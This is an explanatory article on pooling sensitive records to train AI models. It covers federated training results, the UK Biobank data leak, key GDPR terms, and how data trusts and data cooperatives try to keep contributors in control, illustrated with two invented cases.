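# Pooling sensitive data to train AI: data trusts, cooperatives, federated training and the GDPR

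## Why is control lost when sensitive data is pooled for training?

Training a model means running it over many examples and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers come close to the right ones. A model usually handles new cases better when it was trained on varied examples. Hospitals, banks and AI developers hold records that would make good examples, but each holds only part of what a good model needs, and many of the records are sensitive, such as scans, diagnoses, account details and private messages. A data pool combines records from several holders, or makes it possible to use them together, for a shared purpose such as training one model.

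A hospital that keeps its scans on its own computers decides who opens them and why. Once it pools them by sending copies elsewhere, it depends on other people to respect its wishes. Over the past decade or so, lawyers, engineers and governments have devised several ways to pool data without giving up that control. In a data trust, independent trustees manage the data, or rights over it, under a duty of loyalty to the people the trust serves. In a data cooperative, members own the organisation and decide together how it uses their data. In a public permit scheme, a state body makes that decision. In federated training, each holder keeps its own records, trains the shared model on its own machines and sends back only the changes to the model.

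### What holders gain by pooling

A model trained on one hospital's patients often does well there and worse elsewhere. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) studied software that outlines healthy organs on scans of children receiving radiotherapy to the upper abdomen, so that staff can steer the beam away from those organs. Two centres took part, and each centre's own model did well on its own patients and worse on the other centre's. A model that learned from both centres did well on both groups of patients. At one centre, it scored 0.06 higher than the local model on the right kidney, on an overlap scale from 0 to 1. At the other, it scored lower than the local model only on the lungs, by less than 0.001.

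*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) covers more centres, 25 in all. The researchers scored each model by ROC–AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Models trained at a single centre averaged 0.845. Federated training raised the average to 0.872, the same as training on all the data in one place, and scores improved at 24 of the 25 centres. The score fell marginally at the other centre, which had the best local model, at 0.898.

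Gains of this size are not assured. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) reports that combining health records from three institutions, after converting them to a common format, raised mean ROC–AUC only from 0.810 to 0.816. With a more conventional prediction method, it rose by 0.002. The most likely explanation for the two results together is that pooling most helps holders with few records or unusual patients, and that a holder with plenty of good data gains little. If so, the holder whose records the others most want has the least reason to join, and will want firm guarantees first.

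Federated training also does not always match pooling the data in one place. In *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular Canal* (2026), a study of dental X-rays, the model trained on all the images in one place generalised best, the federated model came second, and single-site models failed to generalise to other sites. Some data holders therefore still have a reason to hand over copies of their data.

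Many data holders refuse to pool their data. *Rethinking AI data*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, summarises a study based on 25 interviews and two workshops. It says so much valuable data stays on private servers because holders worry about legal risk and confidentiality, and it treats their continuing control after sharing as essential.

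### Two invented cases

In Case A, an American developer offers to train one tumour-detection model on 100,000 scans: 40,000 from a hospital in Munich, 25,000 from one in Lyon and 35,000 from one in Boston. Each hospital wants a model that works on its own patients, but none wants its scans to end up in an insurer's pricing system or an unrelated product of the developer's. It is reasonable to hope that joint training will help. In *Federated Transformer-GNN for Privacy-Preserving Brain Tumor Localization with Modality-Level Explainability* (2026), federated training across sites matched training on combined data at locating brain tumours, while models confined to one site stopped improving sooner. However, both federated and combined training reached an overlap of only about 0.6 with the true outline, so a radiologist would still have plenty to correct.

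Case B concerns a fraud detector. Three AI developers, one of them established in Dublin, each keep misuse data, meaning records of users who tried to do harm with their systems, in this case by asking a chatbot to write scam messages. The developers want to pool these records to train a detector that recognises such requests, because a fraud ring can open accounts with all three and each developer sees only its own share of the attempts. The records contain the text of the requests, account details and sometimes the name of an intended victim.

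Patients in case A may well be glad to help, but a fraudster in case B would never agree to it. A novelist who asked for a convincing scam letter could also lose access to all three services if one developer flagged the request by mistake. The developers are also competitors, so each has to consider what else the other two might do with its users' messages.

### How control slips away

When someone shares a file, they still have it, and so does everyone who copied it. The OECD's *Going Digital Guide to Data Governance Policy Making* traces the risk of losing control to this property. Organisations cannot in general prevent others from reusing their data, copying is easy, and the risk grows as data passes through more parties and jurisdictions.

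In April 2026, de-identified records from UK Biobank, a British charity that holds genetic and health data on more than 500,000 volunteers, turned up for sale on a Chinese consumer website owned by Alibaba. The charity had required researchers to pass an access review and their institutions to sign a contract to keep the data secure. According to AFP's *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China* (2026), the British data minister, Ian Murray, told parliament that the listing involved all 500,000 members and that three research institutions in China had downloaded the data legitimately. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes the episode as a breach of the agreement with the researchers and their institutions. Since 2024 the charity had told researchers to analyse the data on its own online platform without exporting it, but the platform's software still allowed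 them to export files.

In *A message to our participants*, the charity's chief executive, Rory Collins, assured volunteers that the files held no names, addresses, dates of birth or health service numbers, and that, as far as the charity knew, nobody had bought them. The charity suspended the three institutions, which it could do because they had signed its contract. Alibaba had not signed one, so removing the listings depended on cooperation from the company and the British and Chinese governments. The charity could see the listings only because the seller advertised in public, and it would have had nothing to find if the data had been resold privately.

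Copies obtained before the 2024 rule are harder still to deal with. Many research groups around the world still hold them, according to BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*. The committee recommended removing these copies, and the charity accepted all nine of its recommendations, but such a recall depends on the holders' honesty.

UK Biobank is simpler than a pool because a single holder gives out the records. In case A, each hospital would also depend on the security of the other two and of the developer. Suppose the developer hires a company to label the scans, and an employee there keeps 5,000 of Lyon's. Lyon can make a claim against the developer under their contract. It has no contract with the labelling company or with anyone who later receives the scans, so a claim against them would need another legal basis, such as data protection law.

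The scans also influence the model's parameters. A model sometimes memorises parts of its training data, and the OECD accepts that the model itself may then count as data. Anyone who has the model file can copy it as easily as a folder of images. If Lyon pulls out in the second year, the developer can easily delete 25,000 scans from its server, but the model will keep working as before.

### Who decides, what the law permits, what the technology enforces

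People use "control" for three different powers, and a contributor can have one without the others.

Decision control is the power to approve or refuse a use. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that private owners, a state regulator or a community acting collectively can hold it. In case A, the question is whether the developer, a ministry or a committee of the hospitals may approve a second model.

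Legal control is what laws and contracts permit or forbid, which may differ from what the contributor wants. A statute may forbid a use that all three hospitals want, or allow one that Lyon dislikes. Legal control also tends to take effect through a complaint, a fine or a lawsuit after someone has misused the data.

Technical control is what a computer system allows people to do. Garrido-Merchán, drawing on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, treats system design as a tool of governance on a par with written rules. For example, a platform that blocks file exports stops both careless and dishonest users from taking files out.

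In April 2026 UK Biobank had decision control, because it vetted every project, and legal control, because it held signed contracts, but it lacked technical control over exports. In response, it paused the platform, began limiting the size of files that researchers can take off it and monitoring exports daily, and started work on an automated check meant to catch participant data before it leaves. Technical control alone would not be enough. If the developer in case A ran a perfectly sealed server, every scan would stay inside, but the developer could still train whatever it liked.

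Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from the Biobank incident that approval before access is not enough and that oversight has to continue for as long as the data is in use. Inoue adds that secure platforms and audit logs help only where an institution is accountable for how the data is used after access is granted. The argument rests on a single incident, and Inoue does not compare institutions that provide such oversight with institutions that don't. It is consistent, though, with the OECD's *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026), which surveys licences, opt-outs and privacy technology and judges each to be only a partial remedy.

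### The basic terms of the GDPR

When a pool has a European member, much of its legal control comes from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. A few of the GDPR's terms are essential.

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A person can be identifiable indirectly, for example through an online identifier or genetic traits, so scans may still be personal data after the names are deleted. The GDPR gives stricter protection to special category data, which includes personal data on health, ethnicity, religion and sexual life, and forbids its use unless one of a list of exceptions applies. Scans that count as personal data are special category data, and a scam request that mentions a victim's illness may be too.

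A controller is the person or body that decides why and how personal data is used, and it is legally responsible for that use. Several bodies can be joint controllers. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. If the American developer trains the tumour model only as the hospitals instruct, it looks like a processor. If it also decides to use the scans for its own product, it becomes a controller because it has chosen a purpose for the data.

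Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interest, which covers a necessary use that the person's own interests do not outweigh. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People may withdraw it at any time, but withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful, so a patient who withdraws consent after training has finished cannot undo the training that way.

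Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation may not use data in ways incompatible with the purposes it stated when collecting it. The Munich hospital scanned its patients to treat them, and whether training a model is compatible with that purpose depends on a legal test with several factors. The same test applies to the Dublin developer's use of its users' messages for training.

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU wherever they process data, so Munich and Lyon must still comply if they send scans to a server in America. It also covers companies outside the EU when they handle the data of people in the EU to offer them services, so it could apply to the other two developers in case B.

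Some of this may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed by the European Commission. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (October 2026) that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data and to add standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes and keeping the key separately. The member states have yet to settle the text with the European Parliament.

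### Five tests for any arrangement

Trusts, cooperatives, permit schemes and federated training are each meant to give contributors back some of the control they lose when their data is pooled. They can be compared using five questions.

1. Who decides? Somebody has to rule on uses that nobody foresaw at the start, such as the developer's request in case A to train a second model on the same scans. It matters whether the contributors, or the patients, can overrule or replace that person.
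2. Can anyone enforce the limits? A rule that only a contract supports is weaker than one that the software also applies, and either is weak if nobody checks.
3. Can a contributor leave? For Lyon this means getting its scans off the server, and also having some say over a model that has already learned from them.
4. Does it work across borders? A committee that a court in Munich recognises may have no standing in Boston, and the three developers in case B may face different duties over the same message.
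5. Has it worked in practice? Many schemes exist as proposals, legal opinions or pilots. The best evidence is a pool that trained a model people went on to use, while the contributors' limits held.

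## What does a data trust do, and what did the pilots show?

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one person looks after something for another. Suppose a woman transfers some shares to her solicitor, to hold for her grandson until he turns 25. She is the settlor, the solicitor is the trustee and the grandson is the beneficiary. The document that sets up the trust, called the trust deed, lists what the solicitor may do with the shares. The solicitor becomes their legal owner and can sell them and buy others, but only for the grandson's benefit.

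A data trust applies this arrangement to data, or to rights over data. In case A, the three hospitals could be the settlors, an independent board the trustee and the patients the beneficiaries. If the developer asked to train a second model on the scans, the board would have to decide in the patients' interest, even if the hospitals or the developer preferred something else.

### The duty of loyalty

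Trustees have a fiduciary duty to act in their beneficiaries' interests and set their own aside. *Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) argued that personal data calls for this duty and that the ordinary duty of care is too weak. A duty of care requires only reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A trustee may receive a fee, but may not otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the beneficiaries'. If a beneficiary sues, the trustee has to show that they acted properly. A court can also supervise and enforce the trust.

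The duty limits who can be a trustee. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin suggested using economic and tax incentives to get companies that collect data to accept some fiduciary obligations to their users. Delacroix and Lawrence object that such a company would owe loyalty to both its users and its shareholders, like a doctor who holds shares in the company whose drugs she prescribes. By the same reasoning, the developer in case A could not be the trustee, and a hospital would be an awkward choice because it wants the model.

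The PHG Foundation's *Are data trusts trustworthy?* argues that trustees generally take on heavier legal obligations than the parties to a contract, and that their willingness to do so is a sign that they deserve trust. These obligations may also make trustees hard to recruit.

### Two meanings of the term

Delacroix and Lawrence want people to form trusts themselves by pooling their rights over their data. The GDPR lets people demand a copy of their data, move some of it to another service and, in some circumstances, insist on its deletion. Few people use these rights. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations reported never receiving a request for a copy, although the right was more than 15 years old. A trustee who could exercise these rights for thousands of people would have bargaining power, because an organisation that broke the trust's terms could lose all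 those people's data at once.

They also want many trusts with different terms. One might give data freely to medical researchers while another asked for payment, and people could switch between them. A trustee can set the rules while the records stay with whoever holds them.

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that promotes data sharing, uses "data trust" more broadly, for "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". Under this definition, companies or public bodies can supply the data, and the steward need not hold anyone's GDPR rights. In *Data trusts in 2020*, the institute objected to reserving the term for the collective assertion of data rights, which it saw as only one use of a trust. Delacroix and Lawrence doubted that frameworks for sharing data between organisations had anything in common with legal trusts.

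Some data trusts would operate under English trust law, others would use contract, company or charity law, and others only take inspiration from the roles of settlor, trustee and beneficiary (Milne, Sorbie and Dixon-Woods, 2021, *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance*). Someone who contributes data to a trust in name only may be unable to enforce the trustee's duty of loyalty in court.

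### Three legal difficulties

Lawyers dispute whether English law allows data to be held in trust. The Open Data Institute's *Data trusts*, a 2019 legal report by Queen Mary University of London and two law firms, concluded that data cannot be property in the sense trust law requires. English judges have long been reluctant to treat information as property. In a 2014 case about a database of subscribers, Lord Justice Floyd said that the physical medium storing information and the rights the information gives rise to can be property, but that the information itself has never been property.

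Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust holds rights, so it does not matter whether data is property. Money in a bank account is legally a claim against the bank, yet solicitors routinely hold clients' money in trust. In a dispute between the boxing promoters Don King and Frank Warren, the English courts accepted a trust over the benefit of contracts that the parties could not transfer. The reply seems right, but it means the power of a data trust is limited by the strength of the rights people put into it.

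Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person appoint a non-profit body to complain to a regulator or go to court for them, and to claim compensation where national law allows. It does not mention the rights to obtain, move or delete data. Delacroix and Lawrence concluded that people could not hand those rights to a trustee without new legislation, though they thought a national law to allow it would probably be compatible with EU law. The preamble to the Data Governance Act, a 2022 EU law on data sharing, states that GDPR rights are personal and that people cannot waive them. The European Commission's draft also ruled out delegating them to a data cooperative, but the final text omitted this ban.

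Delegating a right does not waive it. A patient who asks a solicitor to request her hospital records still has the right to request them herself. The most plausible reading is therefore that a trustee can act as a person's agent but cannot take the right away. This protects patients but weakens the trustee's bargaining position, because a trustee who promised a developer five years of scans could not stop a patient from withdrawing consent in the second year.

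People's GDPR rights over hospital data are also limited. The right to move data covers only data that the person provided, and only where the organisation relies on consent or a contract. A researcher may refuse to delete data if deletion would seriously impair the research.

The remaining difficulty is using trusts across borders. Trusts developed in English courts and are familiar mainly in countries whose law derives from England's. Germany has the *Treuhand*, a fiduciary arrangement that rests mostly on contract. France introduced a similar device, the *fiducie*, in 2007, but only certain regulated businesses and lawyers may act as its trustees. The Hague Trusts Convention of 1985 obliges the countries that ratified it to recognise trusts created under foreign law and treat the trust's assets as separate from the trustee's own. Those countries include Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland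 and the United Kingdom. France and the United States signed the convention but did not ratify it, and Germany did neither.

Delacroix and Lawrence are optimistic because other legal systems have offices that do much of a trustee's work. But a trust can pool data rights only if its members have them, and those rights vary by country, as a January 2021 workshop on different countries' approaches concluded. The workshop was held by the Data Trusts Initiative, a research programme hosted at the University of Cambridge. A patient in Boston, for example, has no general right to deletion to put into a trust.

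### The 2019 pilots

The British government paid for three pilots, which the Open Data Institute ran from December 2018 to 31 March 2019. The pilots covered very different kinds of data, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that worked on two of them.

- The wildlife pilot, with the conservation technology network WILDLABS, asked whether a trust could make video and sound recordings from the wild easier to share, with the long-term aim of reducing illegal trade.
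- The food pilot, with the non-profit organisation WRAP, asked whether a trust could help to reduce food waste.
- The Greenwich pilot, with the London borough and the Greater London Authority, considered data on energy use, parking spaces and charging bays for electric cars. Researchers also asked Londoners for their hopes and fears about a trust that collected readings from heat sensors in homes, as Involve's *Could "data trusts" increase trust in data?* recounts.

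The pilots produced designs and lessons. The Open Data Institute reported "huge demand" for data trusts but judged UK trust law "inappropriate" for them, and recommended more work to find a suitable corporate form. Its chief executive, Jeni Tennison, asked for money for the next phase of projects such as the wildlife pilot. Four months was enough to learn what organisations wanted from a trust, but not whether trustees would refuse a profitable request or catch someone breaking the rules.

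Involve (2019), a British charity that organises public participation, concluded from the pilots that each trust needs a decision-making process designed largely for it. If so, a second trust will not be much cheaper to set up than the first.

### The pilots of 2021–2025

The Data Trusts Initiative later funded three pilots closer to the bottom-up idea, including one in Brixham, a fishing town in Devon. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023) describes the Brixham pilot's aim as empowering the community in how it shares and uses data. There seems to be no published account of what the trust did next.

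The General Practice Data Trust pilot is the best documented. In May 2021 the body that managed English health data announced that it would collect coded records from family doctors' practices unless patients opted out. More than a million people opted out within a month, and the programme stopped. To find out why people had opted out, Redhead, Bowden and colleagues surveyed 184 patients and 86 doctors, interviewed 18 people and held two online focus groups with 22 participants (*Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, 2024).

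Focus group participants were generally willing to share their records for research that helped the health service, but many distrusted private companies that would profit. They wanted some control over who used the records and why, trustees with clear responsibilities to patients, and a remedy if something went wrong. Some also worried that a data trust would become another "little silo" or have "a compliant board of trustees". The groups over-represented people with experience of health care, so they are better evidence of which objections exist than of how common those objections are.

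The study produced a detailed design for a data trust, though it never aimed to set up a working one. Redhead and colleagues reject an ordinary company because its directors owe their loyalty to the company. They propose a charitable incorporated organisation, a British form of charity that can sign contracts in its own name. Its members could elect trustees, remove them in some circumstances and change the constitution. Committees could approve researchers and charge companies more for access. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, would probably lack the resources to supervise the organisation.

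Trustees of a bottom-up trust owe loyalty to the people whose data they manage, but the proposed charity's beneficiaries would be the general public. Its trustees could lawfully approve a use that helped the public even if many contributors disliked it, so the vote would be contributors' main protection.

The Born in Scotland pilot was named after a study of mothers and babies. According to the University of Warwick's *About the Project*, the researchers aimed to build a pilot data trust that could serve as a framework for others, and to find out what participants wanted. The University of Edinburgh's *Views and preferences of BiS participants around data trusts* (2025) describes the design of a focus group in which up to 15 participants would watch a three-minute video, then discuss what a trust should achieve and whether they would let one manage their health data.

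*Data Trusts for Health Research* (Bell, 2025), an abstract for a conference talk that did not go ahead, lists participants' preferences among the project's key findings but does not describe them. The team does not seem to have published the preferences elsewhere. Even a full report would reflect the views of at most 15 people, all of whom had volunteered for a discussion.

*Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, a British focus-group study, is a better guide to what case A's patients might want. Participants asked for regular audits, clear consequences for breaches and explicit limits on how long researchers keep data. One worried that data derived from the original records might survive after the originals had gone, as a trained model can.

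### Toronto, and trusts that already operate

The best-known proposed data trust never held any data. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a new waterfront district in Toronto with sensors in its public spaces, and proposed a "Civic Data Trust" to manage the sensor data (Duncan, 2023, *Data protection beyond data rights*). The company abandoned the whole project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty. The project's failure is little evidence of how a trust would have performed, but it illustrates a problem of independence, because the company that wanted the data also proposed the body that would manage it.

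Duncan's example of a functioning data trust is the Johns Hopkins Medicine Data Trust, which governs how an American hospital group shares information internally and with outside partners. It may well have approved the use of data to train models, but it is the group's own arrangement for managing data, not one that patients set up to bargain for them.

The Michigan BioTrust, which Milne and colleagues describe, is closer to a real trust. The state's health department keeps dried blood spots from newborns and accepts fiduciary responsibilities to the population they came from. A management group decides on research proposals, with advice from scientists, an ethics committee and a community board that meets twice a year. Milne and colleagues found little evidence on whether the board had made any difference.

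UK Biobank is a charity, so its directors are trustees under charity law, and researchers have trained models on its records. But the directors' duty is to the charity's purposes, and the files still ended up for sale. There seems to be no published case in which an independent trustee, with an enforceable duty of loyalty to the people the data describes, governed the training of a model from approval to use.

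### The critics' case and the reply

Critics can point to six years of pilots that produced many designs but no documented working trust, and can argue that a contract does the same job with less legal uncertainty. Hospitals already share data through secure platforms, and the PHG Foundation notes that trust law does not commonly govern these platforms. A trustee's loyalty does not by itself stop an employee from copying files. *Health data stewardship*, which compares data trusts with data cooperatives, argues that either form needs built-in accountability before people will trust it.

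Delacroix and Lawrence answer that contracts cannot easily replicate a court's power to supervise a trustee. This advantage is somewhat smaller than it looks, because English and German law both let the parties to a contract give enforceable rights to outsiders such as patients. Their argument is stronger for uses that nobody foresaw. If a contract doesn't mention a second model, each side is free to pursue its own interest, while a trustee must still consider what would serve the beneficiaries.

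The 2019 pilots and the General Practice study were never meant to run a data trust, so the lack of a track record counts less against trusts than it might seem. But this gives no reason to expect that a trust would work.

### A trust for the three hospitals

In case A, the patients could in theory form a bottom-up trust, but those in Munich and Lyon would contribute GDPR rights that have gaps, and those in Boston would contribute different rights. Making the hospitals the settlors would be more practical. Each hospital would keep its scans and give the trustee the right to license them for tumour detection. The developer would sign its contract with the trustee, who would also hold the rights to the finished model.

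The deed should name the patients as beneficiaries. For example, the developer might offer the hospitals a discount in return for training a second model on the scans, one that predicts how long a patient will live. Trustees who served the hospitals might accept, but trustees who served the patients would have to consider what an insurer could do with such a model, and could refuse the offer or forbid the model's sale to insurers.

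Patients would also need a representative on the board. Milne and colleagues describe a British panel that controls access to data from eight long-running studies and cannot make decisions unless at least one member who has been a study participant is present. A similar rule would make it harder for experts to treat the patients' representative as a token member.

The trust would help less if an employee of the labelling company kept 5,000 of Lyon's scans. Anyone who knowingly receives a house that a trustee wrongly gave away can be made to return it, but information is not property in that sense. The trustee would have to rely on confidentiality and data protection law, so it would do better to keep the scans on a platform that blocks copying. If Lyon left, the trustee could tell the developer to stop using Lyon's scans, and could use its rights over the model to insist on retraining or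 restrict further use, but only if the deed already provided for this.

The Boston hospital could set up the trust under Massachusetts law, but no treaty would oblige courts in Munich or Lyon to recognise it. The trustee would therefore also need contracts enforceable in Germany and France, which means paying for both the trust and the contracts. Involve's *Designing decision making processes for data trusts* suggests that trusts may be most valuable when there are many data providers, many possible uses and different views about them. Three hospitals planning one model could probably manage with a contract that gives an independent referee a veto over new uses. A trust would be easier to justify if thirty hospitals joined, or if the developer expected to return every year with another model.

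## What does a data cooperative do, and can it grow?

A cooperative is a business that its members own and control. Farmers have formed cooperatives to get better prices for their crops, and savers have formed credit unions, which are banks that belong to their customers. Each member normally has one vote, however much they buy, sell or contribute, whereas shareholders in an ordinary company usually get one vote per share.

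Members of a data cooperative vote on who may use their pooled records and for what, and they can stand for the board or leave. They govern themselves, whereas the beneficiaries of a data trust have an outside trustee who owes them loyalty. A cooperative's board members have legal duties, but they mostly carry out what the majority wants. If 600 of 1,000 members voted to sell records to an insurer, the other 400 would struggle to persuade a court that the board had breached its duties.

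Data trusts and cooperatives can overlap. MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative, describes itself in *Cooperative* as a trustee for data collection, and the founders of a data trust could choose a cooperative as their trustee.

### From a vote to a training run

Suppose that 2,000 of Lyon's patients formed a cooperative, and the developer in case A asked it for their scans. The members vote 1,200 to 500 to let the developer train a tumour detector, provided that nobody uses the scans to price insurance. This decision binds only the cooperative, so the board writes it into a licence, a contract that the developer signs. The licence lets the developer train one named model, and requires it to delete its copies by a set date and log the files that each training run loads. If the developer breaks these conditions, the cooperative can sue.

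If the cooperative relies on consent under the GDPR, each patient has to agree personally to release their scans, and a majority vote cannot consent for the rest. If 300 of the 2,000 members refuse, the developer gets the scans of the other 1,700. To check which scans the developer used, the cooperative can compare the training log with the list of files it released, although a dishonest developer could falsify the log. The cooperative would have firmer control if the developer had to run its training program on the cooperative's own computers.

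Salus Coop, which began in Barcelona in 2017, has turned people's preferences into a licence for health research. About 600 people judged more than 8,000 scenarios that varied in who wanted the data, which data they wanted, what they would study and how they would share the results. People agreed to donate in 87% of the cases where a public body or university would study chronic or rare diseases and publish openly, and in 38% of the cases in the least popular group of scenarios. Offers of money made no difference. The resulting licence has five conditions: research on chronic or rare diseases, non-commercial users, free sharing of results, protection of privacy, and the right to change one's mind at any time.

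The licence made the most popular combination a rule for everyone. It excludes private companies that would study the same diseases and publish openly, although people said yes to them 72% of the time. Members did not really decide this either. Salus listed 46 members in May 2024, so most of the 600 people who answered had no vote in the cooperative.

Organisations that already represent a community can write such terms without founding a cooperative. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three groups that represent people with dwarfism or impaired vision. Each group was collecting 400 photos that developers could use to make image generators portray its members better. The groups added clauses on permitted uses, excluded sectors and respectful representation to Creative Commons licences, which are standard copyright permissions. They still worried about monitoring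 and enforcement, with good reason, because they planned to publish the photos openly.

### What the existing cooperatives have pooled

MIDATA, founded in 2015, stores data from health apps on an encrypted platform. According to MIDATA's *My Data*, people decide case by case whether to share their records with researchers, and an ethics board elected by the members reviews each request. Account holders can share data without becoming members, but then they have no vote. The members' assembly elects the cooperative's board and can change its rules, but only residents of Switzerland may join, as MIDATA's *Become a member* explains. Onlineinfo.ch's business listing *MIDATA Genossenschaft* (2026) showed the cooperative as active in June 2026. MIDATA does not seem to publish its membership figures or any example of an AI model trained on its members' data.

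Salus built an app that let people contribute data to particular studies. In one study, they answered questions about their habits to help researchers learn how pollution affects thinking and rest, according to Punt TIC's *Do you know SalusCoop mobile app*. Salus was still presenting its work in May 2024, but it is unclear whether it runs any studies now, and there is no sign that anyone trained a model on its data.

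Driver's Seat was larger. Thousands of American ride-hailing and delivery drivers shared data through its app, and the cooperative sold data to cities and transport agencies and helped drivers to earn more (Bietti, Etxeberria and colleagues, 2021, *Data Cooperatives in Europe*). It could not support itself as a cooperative. Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?*, report that most of its services survive under a different legal structure, and it now belongs to a research group at Princeton University. There is no documented case of it training a model either.

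Two newer projects aim more directly at AI. In November 2025 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, launched the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities and institutions publish datasets on terms they choose. It distributes Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' speech recordings that developers have long used to train speech recognition, so it is the only one of the five with a clear link to trained models. When the platform launched, though, Mozilla ran it, and the volunteers did not own it or vote on its licences.

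The First International Data Union, created in 2025, aims to keep its members in control of their conversations with chatbots. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, mentions it as a response to ChatGPT's growing memory of past conversations. There seem to be no published membership figures and no evidence that the union has negotiated with a developer yet.

### What one person's record is worth

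Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on the conversations of 10 million users, and the model becomes $1 million more valuable each time the number of users doubles. Each extra user then adds less value than the one before, as is common in machine learning. If one user withdraws, the developer loses about 14 cents. If 10,000 withdraw together, it loses about $1,400, still 14 cents each. Five million would have to withdraw for it to lose $1 million, or 20 cents each.

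If a user spends half an hour reading the terms and moving their data, and values their time at $20 an hour, joining a data union takes $10 worth of their time. Five million members would together give up $50 million worth of time to gain at most $1 million. The money would be worth it only if joining took less than 36 seconds.

Chat users would do better to bargain over terms. The same five million people could demand that the developer stop using their conversations for advertising, and it would have reason to agree if stopping cost it less than $1 million. But if the developer changed the rule for everyone, people who never joined would benefit too, so each user has a reason to leave the bargaining to others. A union could avoid this by negotiating terms for its members only.

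Rare diseases are different because a cooperative can sign up enough of the patients to gain bargaining power. Suppose 500 people have a disease, and a drug company would pay $2 million for a model that predicts how it progresses. The model needs at least 300 patients' records. A cooperative with 150 members has no bargaining power, because the company can approach the other 350 patients. Once more than 200 patients join, fewer than 300 remain outside, and the company has to deal with the cooperative. With 400 members, it could ask for up to $5,000 each, far more than joining costs. A single record is still worth little, since the cooperative could lose one member and have 399 left, more than the model needs.

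Patients may prefer to ask for a cheaper drug or published results, and they have a reason not to hold out too long, because they need the research. A study of 28 patients had suggested that lithium slows amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease. *Taking patient involvement seriously* describes how 348 ALS patients, organised through the website of the American company PatientsLikeMe, took lithium and refuted the finding. The company was not a cooperative, so the example is better evidence for pooling rare records than for any form of ownership.

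Rarity also helps only when somebody wants the data. Nicole and colleagues found that drug companies had already acquired the health data that could make them money. Salus could offer unusual data, such as air quality and people's social circumstances, but companies would not pay for it.

### Funding and growth

For their first report, in January 2025, Nicole and colleagues interviewed 16 experts on cooperatives, data rights and the digital economy. A workshop with more than 38 participants followed at Georgetown University. The experts described a field with much theory and few working examples. Several thought that personal data has no value of its own and that a cooperative would have to sell services or insights based on it. They expected direct payments to members to be small, particularly at first.

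A new cooperative needs software before it has anything to sell. Bietti and colleagues conclude that non-profit status brings grants and tax relief, but probably not enough money for software and marketing. Salus depended on outside help, and Saluscoop (2020) credited the Mobile World Capital foundation and other institutions with supporting its first four years. Nicole and colleagues explain in their July 2025 report that venture capital is a poor fit because investors expect to sell their stake at a profit, while a cooperative is meant to stay in its members' hands. Bringing in investors can also dilute the members' control.

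User Cooperative, a start-up developing a web browser, promises each member one vote and a share of profits in proportion to their clicks. But to prevent an early takeover, it will not let members vote until it has 1.5 million members and $15 million in total revenue.

Nicole and colleagues think cooperatives can grow by federating, so that many small ones share infrastructure but keep their own members and votes. More than 900 electricity cooperatives serve over half of US land. But they had help from federal loans, and people already wanted electricity. A data cooperative has to persuade members to join before it has enough data to offer them much in return. Nesta calls this a cold-start problem. It adds that negotiating for millions of people is expensive, and that unions could drift from their members' wishes if few take part.

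The most promising way around the problem is to start from an existing membership. A food platform in the Indian state of Kerala recruited through a cooperative bank where more than 1,000 farmers were already registered, and the bank and local self-help groups kept control of the farmers' data. An Indian research institute that favours such projects wrote this case study. Founders or executives wrote many of the other case studies in the July report, and both of its publishers campaign for more decentralised technology, so the report's account of the obstacles is more persuasive than its optimism.

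### Who governs the model

A cooperative can control its data and still lose control of what a developer makes from it. In *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026) study this problem in projects run by artists. They distinguish storage (who holds the files), circulation (the terms on which others may use them) and learning (who may train a model, and who governs the result). They find that creators have gained power over storage and circulation, but can usually only agree or refuse to take part in learning.

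TRANSFER is a cooperative of digital artists that grew out of a New York gallery. Each artist keeps an archive on a storage drive in their own studio, members vote every quarter, and the cooperative shares out its sales commission each year. A member can withdraw a work from the archive, but could not withdraw it in the same way from a model trained on it. In another project, the Choral Data Trust, 15 British choirs recorded songs for training, and outside partners could use the recordings to build models for an exhibition. The choirs agreed to the training, but they do not decide who may adapt the models or what happens to them after the exhibition.

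Perry and colleagues rely on a handful of arts projects, and one co-author, Kelani Nichole, founded TRANSFER, but their point also applies to health data. Salus's licence requires researchers to share results freely, which might oblige them to publish a trained model, but members would have no vote on how anyone then used it. A cooperative can get that control by insisting on owning the model or on a veto over new uses. A developer will accept such terms only if it cannot easily get the data elsewhere, so the outcome again depends on bargaining power. A cooperative could avoid the negotiation by training a model itself, but Perry and colleagues list the cost of computing as an open problem for small groups.

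### A cooperative of hospitals

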